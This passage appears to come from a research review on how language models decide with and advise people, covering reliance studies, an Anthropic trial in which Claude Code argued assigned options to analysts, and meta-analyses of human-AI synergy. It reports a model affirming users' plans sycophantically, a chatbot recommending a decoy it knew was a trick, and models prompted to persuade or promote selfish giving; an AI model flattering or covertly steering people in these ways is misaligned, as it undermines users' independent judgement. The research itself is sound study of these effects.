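| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 |

The models usually responded to evidence about the partner, which suggests that they updated their beliefs, but they often chose actions that were too cautious. In a contract scenario, the best choice was the cheap default contract if the partner had passed a quality check, and a contract with performance incentives if the partner had failed. Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose a more protective contract after a failure than after a pass, but they overpaid both times, choosing the incentive contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure.

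Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs at all. Some models also missed chances to learn at little extra cost. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for following one adviser. But following one shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one was. Over all three rounds, following one adviser costs 8.68 and reserving both costs 9.28. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet made the better long-term choice once and Haiku never did. When an explicit audit offered the same information, Sonnet bought the audit in all seven matched scenarios where it was worth the price.

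Several models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, Sonnet supported the partner who would improve most. Supporting the other partner would have reduced the expected cost from 14.3 to 12.4, because that partner's work mattered more to the result.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so the models didn't have to estimate them. GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Poor estimates of the partner's state were therefore only part of the problem. The models never stated their own estimates, so Chu and Huang inferred the models' beliefs from their choices. The partners were simulated, each model went through each scenario only once, and some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's failures were answers in the wrong format.

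### When the best worker would rather not do the job

A human partner also has preferences about the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 models to play a manager who assigns projects to a human employee or an AI system. Each prompt gave the difference in expected accuracy between the two and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. The accuracy figure already included any effect of enjoyment on effort, so a manager who cared only about results had no reason to consider enjoyment.

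The researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

P(human) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)))

The ratio b/c is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. For people, it was 3.46 when the prompt did not mention the stakes. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the employee had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than usual to offset the difference. People gave more weight to sparing someone unpleasant work (a ratio of 3.01) than to giving someone pleasant work (4.05).

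Most models also gave enjoyment some weight, but the amount varied widely, even among models in the same family. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker. Grok 4.20 mostly chose the human only when the human was both more accurate and would enjoy the work. Six models cared more about providing pleasant work than about preventing unpleasant work, the opposite of the human pattern.

People and all 21 models gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment when a project was labelled as higher stakes, and 20 of the models shifted more than people did. For people, the exchange rate, or the number of points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy, rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high stakes. Compared with people, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, but 19 gave it less at high stakes. Eleven models had a high-stakes rate above 20, which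 means an employee would need more than 100 points of enjoyment, the top of the scale, to offset a 5-point difference in accuracy. At high stakes, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy for five models.

A company could reasonably want either policy. The risk is that one word in a prompt can largely determine whether an employee's wishes count. The study can't show how a model would treat a real employee, because the workers were imaginary and the prompt expressed their wishes as exact numbers. The human participants were paid to play a manager online and were all in the United States, so their choices may differ from those of managers at work.

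### Expecting people to be too rational

A model that works with someone often has to predict what that person will choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles that people had already chosen between. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy.

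GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with people's actual choices. Reasoning did not reliably improve the predictions. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but increased its mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160 because it made the predictions too extreme. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people had been.

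This assumption could be expensive in a negotiation. Suppose a model is settling a claim with someone who has a 70% chance of winning $100 in court. If it assumes that people maximise expected value, it will predict that the person will reject anything below $70. But with the typical human parameters from the earlier prospect theory example, the person would value the court case at about $49 and accept $60, so the model would offer at least $10 too much.

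The same assumption can distort what a model learns about someone. If the person accepts $60, the model may conclude that they need the money immediately or doubt their case, when they simply prefer certainty. That mistake could then affect its later advice.

People make a similar assumption about one another, so they may not notice the model's mistake. Liu and colleagues showed the models 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the ranking expected if the chooser were rational. A model can therefore interpret behaviour much as people do and still be poor at predicting it. The study tested only older models. It also did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so it can't show whether a human partner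 would have predicted them better.

### Scripted partners and live people

In these experiments, the model's partner is a sentence in a prompt, a simulation or a record of people's past choices. A live person can explain an objection, spot a mistake or be persuaded by the model's reply, and each of these changes what the model reads next. Few studies run the same model on the same task both alone and with a live person. Studies with live participants usually measure the person's decision, so they often can't show whether the model would have recommended something different without the person's input.

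Researchers could test this by recording the model's choice on a set of cases, then having people work through the same cases with it. They could also replay each conversation to the model with the person's opinions removed but the facts left in. If repeated runs of the original conversation gave a stable answer and removing the opinions changed it, the opinions probably caused the original recommendation. The live conversations need real people, because a script would fix in advance how the user responds to the model.

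## How a model's advice changes what people decide

Relying on a model's advice means acting on it. Reliance differs from trust, which Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, describe as a willingness to accept vulnerability to someone else. For example, a patient can trust a doctor and still not take the tablets. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been better.

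### How researchers measure reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone expects a house to sell for £300,000, a model estimates £360,000 and the person settles on £320,000, the weight given to the model's advice is 20,000/60,000, or one third. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people usually move about that far towards another person's advice, even when meeting halfway would be more accurate.

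To identify overreliance when the answer is a choice, researchers need to know which option is right and what the person would have picked without help. A single case of overreliance can still come from a sensible habit. Suppose a person alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, a model gets 80 right, and their errors are unrelated. Of the 20 questions the model gets wrong, the person would have got about 12 right. Someone who always follows the model overrelies on those 12 questions but gets 80 right overall instead of 60. To do better, the person would have to know which 12 they were.

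Many professional decisions can't be checked against a right answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) starts from a study in which 42 research teams analysed the same immigration data and reached different results, partly along ideological lines. The paper reports that AI agents reproduced 72% of that ideological gap. A majority of independent human experts passed 78% of the agents' reports, although the reports reached opposing conclusions. If an analyst accepts one of those conclusions on an agent's advice, nobody can show that the analyst's own choice would have been better.

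One way round this is to score the quality of each decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared the quality of clinicians' decisions with the quality they would have achieved by always following the AI. Each clinician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice, as a baseline. But scoring decisions this way requires an agreed measure of quality.

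Another method measures influence but not quality. The researcher tosses a coin to decide which of two options the adviser will favour. If the advice has no effect, people will agree with it half the time, whatever they prefer. If they agree at rate m, the adviser's support raises an option's chance of being chosen by 2m − 1, compared with support for the other option.

### The Anthropic trial

Anthropic used this second method in a trial with 50 professional analysts, described in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026). The analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. They had to work out whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and whether the cooperative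 should extend it to all its members.

To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare the farms, which farms to assess and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options, some of which Turner (2026) gives in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. To compare the farms, they could adjust for differences in levels of productivity or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time.

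For each decision, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. They instructed the agent to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to drop it if the evidence supported a different one.

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the farms covered. By the formula above, 86% agreement means the agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points. If no analyst deliberately chose against the agent, the random draw determined about 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent supported.

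Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says they switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it argued for theirs. If those two situations were equally common, these analysts would have agreed with the agent about 77% of the time. Agreement was therefore probably above 86% when an analyst had not already stated a preference.

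The analysts' final recommendations changed much less. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured a different course. With about 25 people on each side, the margin of error on that 18-point difference is roughly 27 points.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, gives the results of a test on the full range of recommendations, including one to prolong the programme. The difference was statistically significant without adjustments (p = 0.037), but not in the main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the direction the researchers expected. A two-tailed test would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual limit of 0.05. The trial therefore gives strong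 evidence that the agent influenced choices of method, but only weak evidence that it influenced the recommendation directly.

The analysts had less room for argument when they made a recommendation, because they already had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, a productivity gain of 3% to 4%. But the result depended on the choices of method, so the agent could still have affected the recommendation through those choices.

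The analysts showed little awareness of the agent's influence. After the task, 77% gave at least one justification that repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said that an argument came from the agent. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who credited it with the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

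An analyst who repeats the agent's argument for difference-in-differences may have known it for years and just found the agent's wording convenient, so the repetition doesn't prove deference. The random draw is better evidence, because it shows that many of the same analysts would have defended the opposite choice if the draw had gone the other way.

Eleven other analysts worked without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with Claude Code. Six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The 11 had chosen their own group and had less experience on average, so the trial can't show that the agent caused either difference.

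The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect, and an agent with no instructions to argue for one side may have much less influence. All 50 analysts worked on the same fictional case. Anthropic ran the trial and develops Claude Code, so the result needs independent replication with other companies' agents.

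Both options in this trial were always defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake. The risk is that many analysts might follow the same agent. If 20 teams choose their own methods, the spread of their results shows how much the conclusion depends on the method. If all 20 use an agent with the same preference, the spread shrinks and the conclusion looks firmer than it is. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes having agents run many plausible analyses of the same data, then reporting how often they produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one.

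### Advice built to be wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions on which following the advice would clearly be a mistake. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. The adviser was Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun, which got these questions wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often got them right, except on the question about Monica's vehicle, so the results don't show how accurate AI advice usually is.

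In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The last three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People had to ask for the advice in the third and fourth experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fifth.

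| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Accuracy fell from 27.5% without the advice to 9.2% with it across the unpaid groups, so the advice did more than replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. On about 18% of the questions, people gave a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a right one, which is overreliance in the strict sense. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid people with AI were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for those without it.

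Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions in the fourth experiment instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments because payment changed the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI. Even when paid, though, people with AI declined far less often than people without it. Based on the fourth experiment's figures, the average paid participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average paid participant without it.

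When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was a reasonable decision given what they believed. That belief was mistaken, but it may have been reasonable at the start, since someone whose chatbot is usually right has grounds to expect another good answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether mostly correct advice reduces "I don't know" responses to the same degree. With such advice, answering instead would often be an improvement.

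People without AI declined to answer much less often in the third experiment than in the others, perhaps because rating their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. The stakes were tiny, and the researchers did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere.

### Advice about giving money away

There is no correct amount to give to charity, and most people can choose an amount without help. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would divide the prize according to the winner's answer. One group first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice.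 After exclusions, 572 people remained, including the human advisers.

People rated the model much higher than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations for trustworthiness, persuasiveness and quality of advice, and by slightly more for rationality. The model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for a human adviser, and it gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations much more often. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

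Donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. But the evidence that advice has no effect is fairly weak. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by 5.2 to 1 between the model and the human adviser, but by only 2.4 to 1 between the model and no advice. The 95% interval for the second comparison runs from about £10 less with the model to £1 more, so the experiment can't rule out that the model made people noticeably less generous.

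Maier and colleagues also ran the model alone, which few studies with live participants do. Asked directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In conversation, it suggested an amount 64% of the time, averaging £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model's advice was much closer than its own choice to what ordinary participants thought reasonable, so it had little room to change their decisions. Even so, people in that group gave about £11 less on average than the model suggested, which suggests that they did not simply adopt its advice.

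One weakness is that only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human. Restricting the analysis to those people left the main results unchanged.

### Whether a chatbot reduces human biases

Advice can also correct a mistake a person would have made alone. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI, one could open a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to send a message, but its chatbot was told to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

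The clearest improvements came in the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot:

| Test | What a bias would look like | No AI | Had to consult chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Keeping a worse meeting room more often after paying $300 than after paying $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Choosing a taxi route that is late more often, because the better one failed last time | 32 points | 10 points |
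| Anchoring | Giving a higher estimate of daily US births after seeing 50,000 than after seeing 100 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The chatbot could point out that the money for the room was already gone, or that one bad journey doesn't change the odds on the route. But it could simply give people the number of births, so the smaller anchoring effect probably came more from people copying the answer than from thinking about the question differently.

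In the fourth test, the chatbot made people more susceptible to a pricing trick. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price, meant to make the full package look like a bargain. The decoy worked on people who had to consult the chatbot but not on people without AI. BIT found that the chatbot could identify the decoy as a trick and still recommend the option it was meant to sell.

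When BIT removed the chatbot and gave people similar problems about gym classes and a cinema ticket, the groups no longer differed. The advice had changed particular answers, but people had not learned from it to avoid the bias.

Uneven dropout makes all these comparisons less reliable. 94% of people in the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those with the reflective version. If impatient people were more likely to drop out and more prone to these biases, the chatbot would appear more helpful than it was.

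### Why some advice changed decisions and some did not

Few viewers remember the colour of a turtle, so people answering the film questions had little memory to weigh against a confident answer. People in the donation experiment already had an amount in mind, and it predicted most of the variation in their final donation. But prior opinions don't fully explain how much advice sways people, because the analysts who had stated a preference still abandoned it in 60% of cases when Claude Code argued for the alternative.

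The direction of the advice also matters. Marcoccia and colleagues supplied answers that were wrong for everyone, and Anthropic assigned the agent a side at random before it knew the analyst's view. The donation adviser had no assigned side and mostly went along with the person. If a model encourages a generous person to give and a cautious person to keep the money, it could affect both of them without changing the average donation.

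Experiments suggest that people's values give them limited protection against a model instructed to push them toward a particular choice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to donate real money. The model was explicitly instructed to persuade people by telling them how much good their money would do, and it outperformed the canvassers. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) describes assistants that advised players on how much to contribute to a shared goal. An assistant instructed to promote selfishness had the strongest effect and was the only one that changed what cooperative players gave. It typically suggested giving two to three tokens less, while a cooperative assistant typically suggested giving one more.

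A company could therefore change its customers' donations or purchases by rewriting a few lines of a system prompt. The donation experiment tested a model with neutral instructions, so we can't assume its result applies to a model that has been given a goal.

Expertise seems to reduce the influence of AI advice in some settings. In an exploratory analysis of 240 people making investment decisions, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors moved further towards the AI's advice than advanced investors did. Yet the advanced investors gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust. Like the donation ratings, this is a reason not to use surveys of trust to estimate reliance.

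### Agreeing with the reasons

An adviser can recommend what a person wants to hear but give reasons the person dislikes, or use the person's own values to argue for the option they don't want. Suppose a father who cares most about his family asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for his children. One adviser tells him to decline the promotion because that leaves him free for a bigger offer later. Another tells him to take it because he can use the extra income to look after his children.

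Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a standard questionnaire and showed them eight dilemmas of this kind. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One reached the decision that the person's values favoured, one gave reasons that matched those values, and one did both. People chose to ask the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both about 31% of the time, and the one that shared only the decision about 29% of the time.

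People may have wanted a different view from someone who cared about the same things. This preference weakened when they chose advisers for new tasks, with a shift of 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their view. People also rejected all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, from 12% of choices when it would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

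These are choices between advisers, so they show whom people would ask, not whether the answer would change their minds. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, but someone who values family above achievement might still want the promotion. In the donation experiment, the model gave reasons far more often than human advisers did, and people found it more convincing, but donations hardly differed.

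Reasons can still affect how carefully people check advice. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In that research, agreeing with the AI's conclusion also made people examine its reasoning less. An AI adviser with information about a user's values could exploit both effects by presenting any recommendation in terms the user already accepts.

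This makes a written justification poor evidence of independent judgement. An employer reading an analyst's report can't tell whether its sound arguments came from the analyst or the agent. Asking the analyst to record a choice, with reasons, before using the agent would at least make later changes visible. The 60% switching rate shows that this wouldn't prevent changes, but the employer could then ask what the agent had said that justified them.

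## Whether people and models decide better together

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a model and their decisions improve. This is augmentation, but the model alone might still have decided better than the assisted officers, in which case involving them made the decisions slower and less accurate. Synergy requires the officers and the model together to do better than either does alone. To test for it, researchers have to measure the person alone, the model alone and the two together, but most experiments leave out the model alone.

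### What the person has to add

If a person is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 90, and they disagree in 20, then the model must be right in 15 of the disagreements and the person in five. This is because exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the model has ten more right answers overall. In the 80 cases where they agree, both are right in 75 and both are wrong in five.

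The person now sees the model's answers and makes the final choice, but changes nothing where the two agree. The pair starts with 75 right answers and gains one for each disagreement the person settles correctly. To beat the model's 90, the person must settle more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly. If the person wrongly overrules the model in three of them, they must correctly overrule it in at least four of the five disagreements where the model is wrong.

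Augmentation is much easier. Tossing a coin over every disagreement would settle about ten of them correctly and bring the total to 85, above the person's 80. Always deferring to the model gives 90, and choosing correctly in every disagreement gives 95.

When the model is the more accurate of the two, the general rule is

share of disagreements to settle correctly > ½ + (model's accuracy − person's accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

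If the model improves to 95% and the other figures stay the same, the person needs to settle more than 87.5% of their disagreements correctly. If the model stays at 90% but the two disagree in only ten cases, the model is right in all ten, so synergy is impossible. A person therefore contributes more when their mistakes differ from the model's.

The rule doesn't cover open-ended work such as writing a treatment plan, where people can add the model's ideas to their own instead of choosing between two answers.

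### Hedges' g

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, speed or a grade. To combine them, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores:

g = J × (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

J is a small correction for sample size, about 0.98 with 20 people in each group. If unassisted people average 70 points, assisted people average 76 and the standard deviation is 12, g is 0.49. The average assisted person would then do better than about 69% of unassisted people, if scores follow a bell curve.

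The same six-point gain would give half that g if scores were twice as spread out, so g can't be read as a gain in accuracy.

### Two meta-analyses

The first large meta-analysis of synergy, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments that each tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly covered older prediction programs, not language models. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, with results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. The table gives each average g with its 95% interval.

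| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

Both papers found augmentation on average, but also found that the person and model together did worse than the better of them alone. The intervals for synergy overlap, so the lower 2026 figure isn't good evidence that this shortfall has grown.

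That figure is also based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because the other experiments didn't measure the model alone. Those 54 may be unusual, for instance if researchers tend to test the model alone when they expect it to do well. Removing eight outlying experiments moves the average to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

The method can slightly lower the synergy figure. It compares the pair with the person or the model, whichever had the higher average, and chance tends to inflate the higher of two averages. If the person, the model and the pair were all equally good, and a study measured each with 20 participants or runs, the pair would appear to do worse by about 0.13. This bias fades when either the person or the model is clearly better than the other.

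Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2026 data, real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, account for an estimated 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% of the variation in synergy. A hospital or bank therefore can't assume its own result will be near the average. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain of 0.53 may be too high.

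### When pairs do better

In the 2024 data, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

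The 2024 analysis also found losses on decision tasks (−0.27) and a gain on creation tasks (0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 2026 analysis found more augmentation when the model was better than the person, mainly in decision tasks. Experiments that divided the work between person and model showed more augmentation and more synergy. Augmentation was also greater when the model explained its output. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat these patterns as ideas for experiments rather than as causes.

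### A meta-analysis run by agents

Language model agents did most of the work on the 2026 analysis, searching for papers, screening 15,495 records, deciding which papers qualified and extracting the numbers. They could therefore have misread a study's design and put a wrong figure into the average, or wrongly screened out a relevant study before anyone saw it.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had Claude Fable 5.1 check another 30 per stage to test the work of the OpenAI models that ran the pipeline. Claude's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, where the disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in almost one paper in ten, and models from different companies can make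 the same mistake. The synergy figure is more vulnerable to such errors than the augmentation figure because it is based on far fewer experiments.

The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably scarce in it.

### Clinical trials that tested the model alone

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using ordinary reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Expert graders scored their answers without knowing who had used it. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians ran from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit from using GPT-4 but not a modest one.

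Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with the model alone was also exploratory.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the collaboration. They gave 70 physicians the same kind of cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. Some physicians saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards.

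A later trial in kidney medicine, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used GPT-5 and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
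| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Access to a model clearly helped physicians in both later trials, unlike in the 2024 study. As in 2024, though, the assisted physicians did not beat the model. In the nephrology trial, physicians with access closed about half the gap between their unassisted score and GPT-5's.

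The gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues is less certain. They report the model's score when working alone as 87% in their results and 90% in their summary, and that score is based on only 30 answers. The difference between the model and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant.

Their transcripts also showed that the model's analysis often seemed to follow the physician's answer, even though the model had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. This is a flaw in the design because a model that copies the physician's answer gives the physician fewer useful disagreements.

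### Good advice that physicians left out

The largest of these studies, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models), had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases drawn from real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Each physician worked on two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The researchers scored each plan against specialists' ratings of possible actions and gave more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

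Access to AI improved physicians' plans, but assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. This was calculated afterward, so it shows that each side had something to add, but not that physicians could reliably identify what was worth adding. The result also depends on the type of task. Most severe errors by the models were omissions, which a physician can fix by adding a step.

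Physicians in other studies also left many of their mistakes uncorrected. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors with an AI's help.

In some trials, physicians did better with AI than without it, but the trials didn't settle whether physicians with AI do better than AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians using GPT-4 in that trial did not automatically outperform GPT-4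 alone.

Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use it. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, notes that nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and that two of the four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts, so a model's score doesn't reflect the work of getting them from a patient, which may be where a physician is most useful.

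### What theory requires for a gain

People rarely know exactly how good a model is at their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when people without this knowledge can use a model's predictions and be sure of doing better on average than by ignoring them. They compare the person and model together with the person alone, so their "complementarity" is closer to augmentation than to synergy.

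If the person knew precisely how the predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain is much harder to get. It is available if the predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and the model doesn't tend to err in the same direction as the person. If their errors do tend to go the same way, a guarantee requires

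γ < δ × N

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, a measure of how much they move together. δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's predictions and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise.

Suppose the truth and the model's predictions each have a variance of 1, δ is 0.5 and N is 40%. The person's average squared error, after the best statistical correction, is 0.40. Adding a suitable fraction of the model's prediction to the person's forecast is guaranteed to reduce that error by 0.04 if the model's and person's errors are unrelated and by 0.01 if γ is 0.1, but no reduction is guaranteed once γ reaches 0.2. For a more skilled forecaster, with N at 20%, that limit falls to 0.1, so the model's errors have to differ more from the person's before the model is safe to use.

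Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. On questions about real-world events, people's errors and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining the forecasts did not measurably improve them. On the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts cut the error by about 3%. Some of the correlation on real-world events may reflect luck, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently.

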